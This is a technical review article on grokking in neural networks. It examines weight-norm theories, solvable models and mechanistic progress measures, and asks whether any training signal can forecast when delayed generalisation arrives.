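# Grokking and its precursors: can training signals predict when delayed generalisation arrives?

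## What grokking is and what predicting it would mean

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears in neural network training. The network fits its training examples early but stays inaccurate on other examples, often for ten or a hundred times as many training steps. It then becomes accurate on those as well, although nothing about the training has changed. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described the pattern and named it after a verb in Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*.

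During the long plateau, the usual metrics look much the same whether a run is about to generalise or never will. Researchers have proposed many other measurements that change earlier, but they disagree about whether any of them predicts the jump in generalisation.

### Filling in a table

Power and colleagues trained small networks to complete tables of binary operations, which take two symbols and return a third. One example is addition modulo 97, which adds two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and subtracts 97 if the sum is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The researchers used a random part of the table for training and held out the rest as the test set.

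Their network was a tiny version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting those that encode the symbols. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input shows that 5 is next to 6, so the network can learn arithmetic only from how the training entries relate to one another.

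The run that made grokking famous used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues chose the run's settings to show how late generalisation can come, and they gave no comparable step counts for addition.

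*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, a preprint by Manir and Rupa (2026), reports an example. They trained a plain two-layer feed-forward network on 20% of the addition table (1,882 sums) and tested it on the other 7,527. The network answered every training sum correctly by step 1,000 and passed 99% on the test sums at step 33,000. In between, test accuracy stayed at 19.9%, which they describe as near chance, though guessing among 97 answers would score about 1%. Accuracy was probably higher than that because the network adds together the lists of numbers that represent the two inputs, so it must give 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same answer. About a fifth of the test sums are training sums with the inputs swapped, so memorisation alone would produce a plateau near 20%.

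### The quantities involved

Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the network answers correctly, and test accuracy is the same share for held-out examples. Loss is the quantity that training is designed to reduce. For these tasks, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is ln 97, or about 4.6, if the network spreads probability evenly over 97 answers, and zero if it assigns a probability of 1 to the right answer. Loss can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%, because the network can still become more confident in the right answers.

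Each training step nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the nudge. Weight decay adds a second pull, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × (the nudge from the loss)

Here λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the usual setting of Power and colleagues, decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, though the gradient update can offset this. The weight norm, √(w₁² + w₂² + …), measures the overall size of the weights.

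Memorisation time is the first step at which training accuracy passes a threshold, usually 99%. Grokking time is the first step at which test accuracy passes a threshold, and the delay is grokking time minus memorisation time. In Manir and Rupa's run, the delay was 32,000 steps.

The test threshold varies from paper to paper. Manir and Rupa use 99%. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, use 90%, and Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, uses 95%. Kataria also checked how much the choice matters. Of 356 completed runs, 301 count as having grokked at a threshold of 85%, and 287 at 99%. The difference is small, but it affects the borderline runs, which are the hard ones to predict.

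### What lengthens, shortens or abolishes the delay

The delay depends strongly on the size of the training set. Power and colleagues measured this on a table built from permutations of five objects. When the training set was near 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%, which compounds to a slowdown of five to eight times over five points. With a larger share of the table, the training and test curves rise nearly together and the delay goes away.

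Kataria put numbers on several settings at once, with 384 combinations of settings for small feed-forward networks on modular addition and division. Among the runs that grokked, the fitted rule was

grokking time ∝ (width)^−0.27 × (training fraction)^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64

so that doubling the training fraction cuts the time about fourfold, while doubling the width of the network cuts it by a fifth or less. The rule is rough (it accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of grokking time) and it comes from one author, with a single run for each combination. It also looks too gentle at the low end. From 30% of the data down to 25% it implies a slowdown of about 1.5 times, far from what Power and colleagues measured. Their task and network were different, and Kataria's smallest fraction was 30%, so the formula has never met the region where generalisation becomes scarce.

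Weight decay is the best-studied knob. Manir and Rupa varied it for a four-layer feed-forward network on addition, with three random starts at each value:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 at each | never memorised |

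They conclude that weight decay controls both whether a network groks and when. The top row supports the first claim less strongly than it seems to. Over the middle rows, the delay is close to inversely proportional to the decay, and if that relation continues, a run at 0.00001 would need about 2.2 million steps. We can't tell from three runs that stopped at 400,000 steps whether the jump would have come much later or not at all. The networks at the other end of the table failed in a different way, because they never fitted the training set.

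Other sweeps of weight decay show a similar window at different values. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each setting. None grokked at a weight decay of 0.01 or below, all did between 0.1 and 1.0, three did at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that a much smaller network adding modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. In a mathematically solvable model from *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), however, weight decay changes the delay and the final accuracy but does not decide whether grokking occurs. Power and colleagues' division run fits that conclusion better than it fits Manir and Rupa's, because it generalised without weight decay after close to a million steps.

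Networks generally grok sooner at higher learning rates. On SCAN, a benchmark in which networks translate short commands into sequences of actions, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports grokking times from about 1,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 to about 115,000 at 0.00001. However, Power and colleagues had to keep the learning rate within about a factor of ten for generalisation to happen at all, and 28 of Kataria's runs diverged, mostly where the learning rate was high and the decay low.

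The starting size of the weights can create or remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained a small network to imitate another. When they halved the usual starting weights, the network generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. When they doubled them, it failed to generalise without decay, grokked with a little decay and generalised fast with a lot. With the doubled weights, memorisation took the same number of steps at every decay strength they tried. They also produced grokking on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, where it does not normally appear, by enlarging the starting weights and cutting the training set to 1,000 images.

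These settings interact, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. In one experiment by Manir and Rupa, all five four-layer networks failed without ever memorising the training set. Manir and Rupa take this failure as evidence that deeper networks need extra stabilising mechanisms. But in another experiment in the same preprint, four-layer networks without those mechanisms grokked in all five runs. These networks were twice as wide and were trained with a quarter of the weight decay and three times the learning rate.

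### Why a perfect training score says so little

Two networks can get all 1,882 training sums right in different ways. One stores each answer separately, and the other computes the sum. Both have 100% training accuracy and can have training loss close to zero, but they differ on the test set, where the first is mostly wrong.

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly and still differ widely in how well they generalise. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) divides these cases into benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting, ranging from almost no errors on other data to errors nearly everywhere.

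In Power and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorised the training entries but never generalised within the step budget, even with 95% of the table to learn from. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, its curve looks the same as in the division run.

Test accuracy doesn't help while it is flat either, and test loss can mislead. In the division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Rising test loss is usually a sign of overfitting, so a sensible engineer would have stopped the run during that rise.

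Manir and Rupa's repeated runs show that the early curves are little help in predicting when a network will grok. They trained the two-layer network five times with the same training set but different random starting weights. All five runs had memorised the training set by step 2,000. Four then grokked at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000, and the fifth had not grokked by step 400,000.

A predictor therefore needs more than the level of the usual curves, but the training process may still contain a signal. After memorisation, the weights keep changing and the training loss keeps fluctuating slightly. Some researchers look for warnings in those fluctuations.

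### Whether, soon and when

"Predicting grokking" can mean predicting whether a run will ever generalise, whether it will do so soon, or at which step it will do so. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. At step 20,000, none of Manir and Rupa's five runs had grokked. Four eventually did, and as far as anyone can tell the fifth never will. If "soon" means within the next 20,000 steps, only three runs count, because the fourth did not generalise until step 212,000. Predicting the step itself requires a number and an estimate of how far off it could be.

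Any prediction of whether a network will grok assumes a limit on training steps, even if the limit is unstated. Under Manir and Rupa's budget of 400,000 steps, Power and colleagues' division run would have counted as a failure to grok.

The settings alone partly predict when a network will grok. Kataria tested the fitted rule, with added terms for how the settings interact, by leaving out all the runs at one value of one setting and using the other runs to predict when those would grok. Predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and one in ten was off by a factor of more than about 2.5 to 3.4. The test included only runs that did grok, so it doesn't show whether the settings can predict if a run will grok at all. Its accuracy is still a fair baseline for any signal that requires measuring the inside of a network, since the settings are known before training starts and require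 no extra measurement.

The variation left for such a signal to explain depends on the set-up. When Kataria repeated ten combinations with new random starts, grokking time typically varied by about 8%. Manir and Rupa did five runs with identical settings, and grokking time varied almost tenfold among those that grokked, so only something measured during training could have told those runs apart.

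### Alarms, leads and misses

An invented example shows the terms used to judge such signals. Suppose a network memorises its training data at step 2,000 and groks at step 30,000, a delay of 28,000 steps. Some internal quantity starts at 1.0 and drifts downwards while test accuracy is still flat, which makes it a precursor. Before the run, the experimenter decides to raise the alarm when this quantity falls below 0.6. That happens at step 21,000, so the lead time is 9,000 steps, about a third of the delay.

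If the quantity had crossed 0.6 only at step 29,800, the lead would have been 200 steps. That would be a nowcast, which detects the jump while it is under way and leaves almost no time to act. If the quantity had not crossed 0.6 by step 30,000, the rule would have failed to predict the jump.

The experimenter then trains the network again from different starting weights, and this time it never groks, which makes this a negative run. If the quantity also falls below 0.6 in this run, the alarm is false. If that happens in four out of ten negative runs, the false-alarm rate is 40%.

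Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate. A rule that raises an alarm at memorisation would have given 28,000 steps of warning in the invented run and would never miss a case of grokking, but it would also raise a false alarm in every negative run that memorises.

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) test a signal derived from the probabilities that a transformer assigns to correct answers. Their main rule detected four of five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also gave false alarms in six of the twelve negative runs.

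### The competing claims

Liu and colleagues argued that networks generalise when their weight norm shrinks to a suitable size. Truong and colleagues go further, claiming that the norm causally sets the timing, at least in networks where nothing else rescales the weights. Other researchers have produced grokking while the norm grows, and think that changes in the norm accompany the jump in generalisation but do not cause it.

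A second view is that the network builds the general solution gradually, before test accuracy improves, and that measurements of its internal structure reveal this progress. For modular addition, the solution consists of a few wave patterns. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) proposes a measure that requires no test data and claims it shows whether a run is likely to grok and at roughly which step.

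A third possible source of early signals is the loss and its curvature, meaning how sharply the loss changes as the weights move. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, a curvature-related measure rose before test accuracy did in 11 of 13 SCAN runs. Twelve of the 13 runs grokked, so only one could have produced a false alarm.

In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) scored signals as forecasts across 466 grokking runs and found none that worked on the modular-arithmetic runs. No rule could keep the false-alarm rate there at 5% or below. Some of the runs that never generalised had still built the right internal structure, and they showed more apparent progress than the successful runs did before they generalised. Howe does report usable warnings on MNIST runs and forecasts of one ability in small language models.

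## The case that shrinking weights set the timing

Liu and colleagues attribute the delay to the size of the network's weights. A network can fit its training data at almost any weight norm above a certain size, but it generalises well only within a narrower range of norms. If it memorises the data at a norm above that range, it generalises only after weight decay has shrunk its weights enough. On this view, predicting when generalisation arrives requires knowing how far the norm has to fall and how fast it is falling.

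### Where the good solutions lie

Liu and colleagues first measured how low the training loss can go at each weight norm. They trained networks as usual but rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after every step, so training could change the pattern of the weights but not their overall size. They repeated this at many norms and recorded the training and test loss each time.

With a small training set, the plot of training loss against weight norm looks like an L. The loss is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then drops to nearly zero and stays there as the norm grows. The plot of test loss looks like a U, with its lowest point at a norm called w_c.

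A network whose weight norm is well above w_c soon finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so it barely changes the weights. Weight decay continues to shrink them, and the network generalises when its norm gets close to w_c. If nothing shrinks the weights, the network stays near the first solution it found. Too much decay pushes the norm to the left side of the U, where it is too small for the network to fit anything. This explains why strong decay harmed the tiny networks in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*.

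This account implies that enlarging the starting weights should produce grokking on ordinary data, as it did on MNIST. Liu and colleagues tested this on two other kinds of data, including film reviews. They trained a network on 1,000 reviews with starting weights six times the usual size and a weight decay of 1. It fitted the training reviews within about 100 steps and began to generalise at around step 1,000. With ordinary starting weights and no weight decay, the network generalised early. Because both settings changed between the runs, the comparison can't show which one caused the delay. Accuracy also rose more gradually than it does on arithmetic.

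On the other data set, the network had to predict a physical property of molecules called polarisability. With 200 training molecules and starting weights three times the usual size, test loss fell sharply at around step 10,000. There was no such delay with ordinary starting weights. Neither run used weight decay, so Liu and colleagues infer that something else in the training process must have acted like it. They may be right, but the theory then has no known rate of shrinkage for this case.

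With large training sets, the training and test losses had similar shapes on both kinds of data, and the account predicts no grokking there.

Liu and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why arithmetic networks grok from ordinary starting weights. They argue that a new network represents numbers as unrelated symbols, so to add numbers modulo p, its later layers must learn on the order of p² separate cases. They would need to learn only about p if the representation put the numbers in order. Memorising with the poor representation therefore takes larger weights than generalising with the good one, and a starting norm that suits memorising is too large for generalising. In their transformer trained on addition modulo 113, the norm rose during memorisation, peaked while the network was overfitting, and then fell below its starting value as the network generalised.

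### How long the shrinking takes

If the loss gradient is zero, only weight decay changes the weights, and each step multiplies the norm by (1 − ηλ). After t steps it is

norm = start × (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ start × e^(−kt), with k = ηλ

Setting this equal to the target norm and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(start / target) / k

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, k is 0.001. If the norm is 80 at memorisation and the target is 50, ln(80/50) is 0.47 and the wait is about 470 steps. A target of 50 is realistic because Truong and colleagues recorded norms between 42 and 67 at the jump with this decay, depending on the modulus. Halving the decay doubles the wait to about 940 steps. With the original decay, doubling the starting norm to 160 adds only 693 steps, because the wait depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the starting norm and the target.

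Real runs often take longer than this simple estimate. The norm may still be rising when the network memorises, so it starts to fall later. The loss gradient also doesn't stay at zero. As the weights shrink, the network becomes less confident on the training examples, the training loss rises, and the gradient starts to push the weights outwards again. Suppose this push is constant and would balance the decay at a norm of 45. The norm then approaches 45 ever more slowly, and the time to reach 50 becomes ln((80 − 45)/(50 − 45))/0.001, or about 1,950 steps. That is about four times the simple estimate for the same start, target and decay.

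Liu and colleagues describe what happens at this stage in a toy model of addition. The norm first falls freely. When decay and gradient come into balance, the network drifts along the edge of the low-loss region while its representation of the numbers slowly improves. The total time is

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηλ)

where L is the distance the norm has to fall on a logarithmic scale, h is how far the representation has to improve, and θ is an angle set by the slope of the edge. With less training data the angle is larger, so the drift takes longer, and below a critical amount of data the edge never leads to the general solution. This is a richer theory than the simple waiting time, but it is harder to use for forecasting because the norm reveals neither h nor θ.

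Both formulas imply that the wait is inversely proportional to weight decay. In Liu and colleagues' transformer, this held over roughly a hundredfold range of decay, although some random starts consistently took longer than others. On MNIST, it held for decay values between about 0.1 and 1.0, but at weaker decay the network generalised sooner than the formula implies. In Kataria's fitted rule, doubling weight decay cuts grokking time by about 36% instead of half. There is good evidence that stronger decay shortens the wait, but not for exactly how much.

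### The norm-separation delay law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a preprint by a group of four, tries to turn this waiting time into a theorem. It uses the squared norm, V, and states that

delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V at memorisation / V after grokking)

up to a constant factor, where γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step.

The upper bound comes from an argument that, once the network has memorised, V shrinks on average by at least a fraction ηλ per step. The lower bound comes from an argument that V can shrink by a fraction of at most about 2cηλ per step, where c is a constant that depends on the training algorithm. For pure decay c is 1, so the two bounds differ by a factor of two. In the example above, V falls from 6,400 to 2,500, so the delay would be between 470 and 940 steps. The lower figure equals Liu and colleagues' waiting time, because squaring the norm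 doubles both the logarithm and the rate.

The proof assumes that the network memorises at a norm well above that of the general solution. It also assumes that, after memorisation, the loss gradient is small enough for decay to control the norm and the network behaves almost linearly as its weights move. The preprint's sufficient condition for near-linearity requires a width far above 2,000, but the transformer in the experiments had a width of 128. The researchers argue that the condition is stricter than necessary, because an exponential curve fitted the measured norms almost perfectly.

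The most important assumption is that test loss stays at least a fixed amount above that of the general solution as long as V is above its target. This links the norm to test accuracy. Without it, the theorem would describe how long the weights take to shrink but not when the network generalises. A companion theorem states that grokking requires the norm to be higher at memorisation than afterwards, but its proof rules out only delays caused by this same mechanism.

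The experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that scales the gradient step separately for each weight. With plain gradient descent at the same settings, none of the five networks even memorised the training data. In ten runs of addition modulo 97, V fell towards a floor at a rate of about 0.14% per step. Because V is a squared norm, decay alone would shrink it by 2ηλ, or 0.2% per step, so the shrinking was about 30% slower than decay alone would produce. An outward push from the loss gradient would explain the difference. The preprint instead concludes that AdamW speeds up the shrinking by 41%, because it compares the measured rate with ηλ, which was 0.1%.

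The preprint reports strong correlations between the law and the measurements, including 0.91 between predicted and measured delays over 49 runs with seven moduli. A correlation shows that two quantities move together, though not that they change by the same amount. The reported averages allow a stricter check:

| Change in the set-up | Change the law implies | Change measured |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, modulus 53 instead of 127 | delay 1.7 times as long | 3.6 times |
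| Modulus 97, multiplication instead of addition | delay 1.2 times as long | 3.5 times |
| Weight decay 0.1 instead of 1.0 | delay 8.5 times as long | about 12 times |
| Learning rate 0.0001 instead of 0.002 | grokking time 20 times as long, if the norms stay the same | 119 times |

The law correctly predicts the direction of each change but underestimates its size. Multiplication is the hardest case for it to explain. The preprint attributes the longer delay there to a larger norm at memorisation, but because the law is logarithmic, that larger norm lengthens the predicted delay by only about a fifth. Something other than the distance the norm had to fall must account for most of the extra delay.

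The law also fails to distinguish between runs that differ only in their random start. Over the ten runs at modulus 97, the average predicted delay of 1,251 steps was reasonably close to the measured average of 1,000, but the correlation between predicted and measured delays across those runs was about 0.02. The recorded delays are all multiples of 200 steps, which makes the comparison less precise, but the run with the shortest predicted delay (988 steps) took exactly the average time.

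The researchers used the law to build a forecast that an observer could make soon after memorisation. The observer records V when training accuracy reaches 99%, tracks it for another 100 steps, and fits an exponential curve with a floor. The curve gives the rate of shrinking and an estimate of the final norm. Over 60 runs with the same training settings, the predicted time was off by 34.6% on average and was too late in 57 runs.

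The formula forecasts the jump before it happens and without test data, but the forecast is not very good. The delays varied little (their standard deviation was about 19% of the average), so someone who had watched a few finished runs and always guessed their average would typically have been off by about 15%. The formula needs no finished runs, however, and calibration could partly correct its consistent tendency to predict the jump too late. Its weak point is the estimate of the final norm, because at the measured rate only about 13% of the norm's fall happens in the first 100 steps.

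*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate the weakest weight decay at which a network can grok within a given number of steps. The estimates averaged 0.0185 across five groups of runs, and three of the five fell inside the 95% confidence interval for the measured threshold. The calculation requires the norm that networks settle at after grokking and a constant fitted to earlier runs.

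### Models simple enough to solve

Nobody can derive the grokking time of a large network from first principles, so several groups have studied models simple enough to make the derivation possible. These models also show that generalisation can be delayed even when the weights do not shrink.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained linear networks to imitate another linear network on random inputs. They derived the whole course of training, including exact predictions of how grokking time depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, the number of training examples, the regularisation and the starting weights. They also found that the sudden jump can be an artefact of how researchers define accuracy. Suppose an answer counts as correct when its error is below 0.01, and the error on every test example starts at 1 and halves every 100 steps. Accuracy will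 stay at zero for over 660 steps and then jump to 100%, even though the network has been improving at a steady rate. The test loss would show this progress from the start, and there would be no sudden event to predict.

Other linear models show a delay even without regularisation. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes one in which the delay becomes long when the training data are close to the point where a straight boundary can no longer separate the two classes.

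Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, study another case, in which the weight norm *grows* throughout training. Their model is a linear classifier, which adds a constant, called the bias, to a weighted sum of the inputs and assigns the class by the sign of the result. They assume that the best boundary between the classes passes through the origin, so any nonzero bias shifts the boundary away from its best position.

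Early in training, all the examples influence the bias, so it stays near zero if the two classes are the same size. Later, the examples closest to the boundary (the support vectors) influence it most. If one class has more of them, they push the bias away from zero, and the boundary shifts in the wrong direction. The bias eventually settles at a fixed value while the weights continue to grow, so the bias affects the boundary less and less.

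The fading is extremely slow. The boundary's distance from the origin is the size of the bias divided by the weight norm, and in this model the norm grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the distance requires doubling that logarithm, for example by going from step 1,000 to about step 1,000,000. Vedantam and colleagues prove a lower bound on the generalisation time, and they saw the predicted movement of the bias in a deep network trained on MNIST. Their result doesn't contradict the norm-separation law, which assumes weight decay, but it shows that a long delay alone is not evidence that the norm is falling towards a target.

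*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* contains the most explicit formula. Each example in its model has one useful feature, which is very faint but always indicates the right class, and many uninformative noise features. The model can quickly fit most of the training labels by exploiting chance patterns in the noise, while the weight θ that it gives the useful feature grows slowly from near zero towards 1. Because θ is the product of two trained numbers, it grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so it takes longer to approach 1 if it starts small.

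The time to reach a chosen test accuracy is approximately

T = 1/(2ερ) × 1/(1 − β) × ln[ (1 − θ₀ − β)δ / (θ₀(1 − β − δ)) ]

ε is the strength of the useful feature and θ₀ is its starting weight. With n examples and d noise features, ρ is (n − d)/n. β is λ/(ερ), where λ is the weight decay, and δ is the value that θ must reach for the chosen accuracy. T is training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

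One of the preprint's experiments uses 400 examples, 360 noise features and a signal strength of 0.01, so ρ is 0.1 and the first factor is 500. θ must rise to 0.83 to reach 95% test accuracy. If θ starts at 0.01 and there is no weight decay, the logarithm is 6.2 and the wait is about 3,100 units. Starting at 0.001 instead adds another 1,150 units.

Adding a weight decay of 0.0001 to the first case lengthens the wait to about 3,900 units, because the decay holds back the useful weight as well as the noise weights. At 0.001, the model never reaches 95%. In Liu and colleagues' formula, by contrast, more decay shortens the wait, up to the point where it prevents learning. In their account, the network already has a solution that is too large and decay removes the excess, whereas the network in the *Vignettes* model has to build up a feature that starts too small. From a flat test curve alone,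 an observer couldn't tell which was happening, or whether to raise or lower the decay.

### Which inputs an observer could know

| Source | Inputs | Available before the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, simple formula | learning rate, decay, norm when the fall begins, target norm | all except the target |
| *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* | norm at memorisation, rate of shrinking, norm after grokking | the first two soon after memorisation, the third only by extrapolation |
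| *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* | starting norm, norm after grokking, fitted constant | the last two need finished runs |
| Levi and colleagues | numbers of inputs, outputs and examples, regularisation, starting weights | yes, for linear networks with inputs of the assumed kind |
| Vedantam and colleagues | support vectors, and how test examples lie around the boundary | the first from the training data, the second only by assumption |
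| *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* | signal strength, its starting weight, amount of noise, decay, accuracy wanted | only for someone who knows which feature is the useful one |

The norm-based formulas are missing one input, the target norm. Truong and colleagues found that the target varies with weight decay and the size of the task, so an observer who reads it off a finished run can use it only to predict similar runs.

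Kataria suggests using the ratio of the current weight norm to the norm at memorisation instead. In all 14 runs with an appreciable delay, the norm was lower at grokking than at memorisation, typically 0.42 times as large. Kataria conjectures that grokking occurs when the ratio crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5, whatever the settings. An observer could track the ratio during training, but its value at grokking ranged from 0.31 to 0.54 across the middle half of the runs. If the norm shrinks at a steady rate, the ratio takes almost twice as long to reach 0.31 as to reach 0.54. All 14 runs grokked, so they can't show how often the ratio would fall that far in a network that never generalises. In the same runs, the norm at memorisation had almost no relation to grokking time (a rank correlation of 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster did grok sooner.

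The preprint *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests an early threshold on a related quantity, the null-space weight norm, which counts only part of the weights. Among networks trained by standard backpropagation, every one that later grokked had a lower value at epoch 300 of 15,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) than every one trained without weight decay, none of which generalised. But some networks that were trained with other learning rules and only memorised had lower values than some of the standard networks that grokked, so no single threshold worked across all the learning rules.

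## Gradual progress inside the network before the jump

The weight norm measures how large the weights are, not what they compute. A more direct approach is to work out how a grokked network gets its answers, then look for parts of that method in copies of the network saved earlier in training. Researchers who did this for modular addition found that the method had been forming for thousands of steps while test accuracy stayed flat. On this view, test accuracy jumps when the gradually formed method starts to change the network's answers.

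### How a trained transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer they trained on addition modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and the weight decay was 1. Each step used the whole training set, so one step is one epoch.

The network places numbers on a circle, much as a clock face does with hours. Starting at 8 o'clock and moving on 7 hours brings the hand to 3, because a circle wraps round in the same way as modular addition. At a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network works with the sines and cosines of these angles:

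1. The embedding, the layer that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products, which gives the position of the sum on the circle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

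The score in the last step equals cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network outputs the c with the highest score.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. The cosines of 8 and 7 are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. For their sum, the identities give a cosine of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and a sine of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The score for an answer c is then the sine of 30c degrees. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, only slightly more than the 0.87 for 2 and 4, while 9 scores −1.

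With 113 possible answers, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answers at any single frequency. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widens this margin by adding the scores from several frequencies. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total for the two frequencies is 0.008, against 2 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

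Their evidence for this account is unusually strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they deleted everything else from the scores, the test loss fell by 70%, so the rest had only been adding noise. When they deleted the five frequencies from the last hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers. Networks trained from four other random starts learned the same method with different frequencies (one used 2, 9, 19 and 31).

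### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used these deletions to define two measurements that work on any saved copy of the network. Both begin with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the table of scores for all input pairs as a sum of waves.

Restricted loss is the loss after setting to zero every wave except a constant and those that represent a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the trigonometric method alone would give good answers. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. A memorising network spreads its answers over all the frequencies, so removing five of them raises its loss only slightly. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the trigonometric method for examples it had memorised.

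In the main run, the two measures split training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

A circuit here means the parts of a network that together carry out one method. The weights shrank smoothly while the circuit formed, then sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. Test performance jumped during cleanup, after the network had built the general method.

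Excluded loss thus started to rise about 8,000 steps before test loss dropped, but the start of the rise is little help in predicting when the drop will come. All five of Nanda and colleagues' runs finished memorising at around step 1,400, then grokked at different times. If excluded loss starts to rise when memorisation ends, it would start to rise at about the same step in every run. Any information about timing must then come from how fast the curves move afterwards.

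They also show a run without weight decay, which never grokked. Its excluded loss didn't rise, so the measure would not have given a false alarm, but one such run is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Hidden progress on parity

Nanda and colleagues took the idea of a progress measure from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks to predict a label from a string of n values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the values at k positions, and the network has to discover which positions count. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label no better than chance. Most of the networks stayed close to 50% error for a long time and then improved rapidly.

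Results from Barak and colleagues suggest that the plateau does not come from a blind search for the right positions. A blind search would also produce a plateau, because the network would look no better until it hit on those positions, but some runs should then get lucky almost immediately. In a million runs, none succeeded near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Making the network wider eventually stopped helping, whereas a wider blind search would try more possibilities at once.

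Barak and colleagues explain that, from the first step, the gradient is larger for the weights on the relevant positions. In the simplest case, a single unit adds up its inputs with every weight set to 1 and outputs the total if it is positive. For five inputs and a label that depends on two of them, their formula gives an average gradient with magnitude 0.1875 for each of the two relevant weights and 0.0625, with the opposite sign, for each of the others. Training therefore raises the relevant weights and slightly lowers the rest, even though this unit alone cannot represent the answer. For longer strings, the difference is smaller and takes more examples to detect. They prove that certain two-layer networks can learn parity this way with a very large batch of examples at each step. In their experiments, much smaller batches also worked.

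This explanation led to a simple measurement, the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew during the plateau and behaved differently when the network was trained on noise. Computing it doesn't require knowing the secret positions.

They also solved a simplified network exactly. Its error stays at or above 49% for nearly all of training, because each relevant weight grows at a rate that depends on the size of the others. When k = 4 and all weights start at 1, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to its own cube. Each reaches 1.4 halfway through training, 3.2 after 90% of the time and 10 after 99%. Extrapolating linearly from the growth rate at the halfway point would overestimate the remaining time to reach 10 about twelvefold. Progress in this model is continuous, but forecasting from it requires knowing the shape of the curve.

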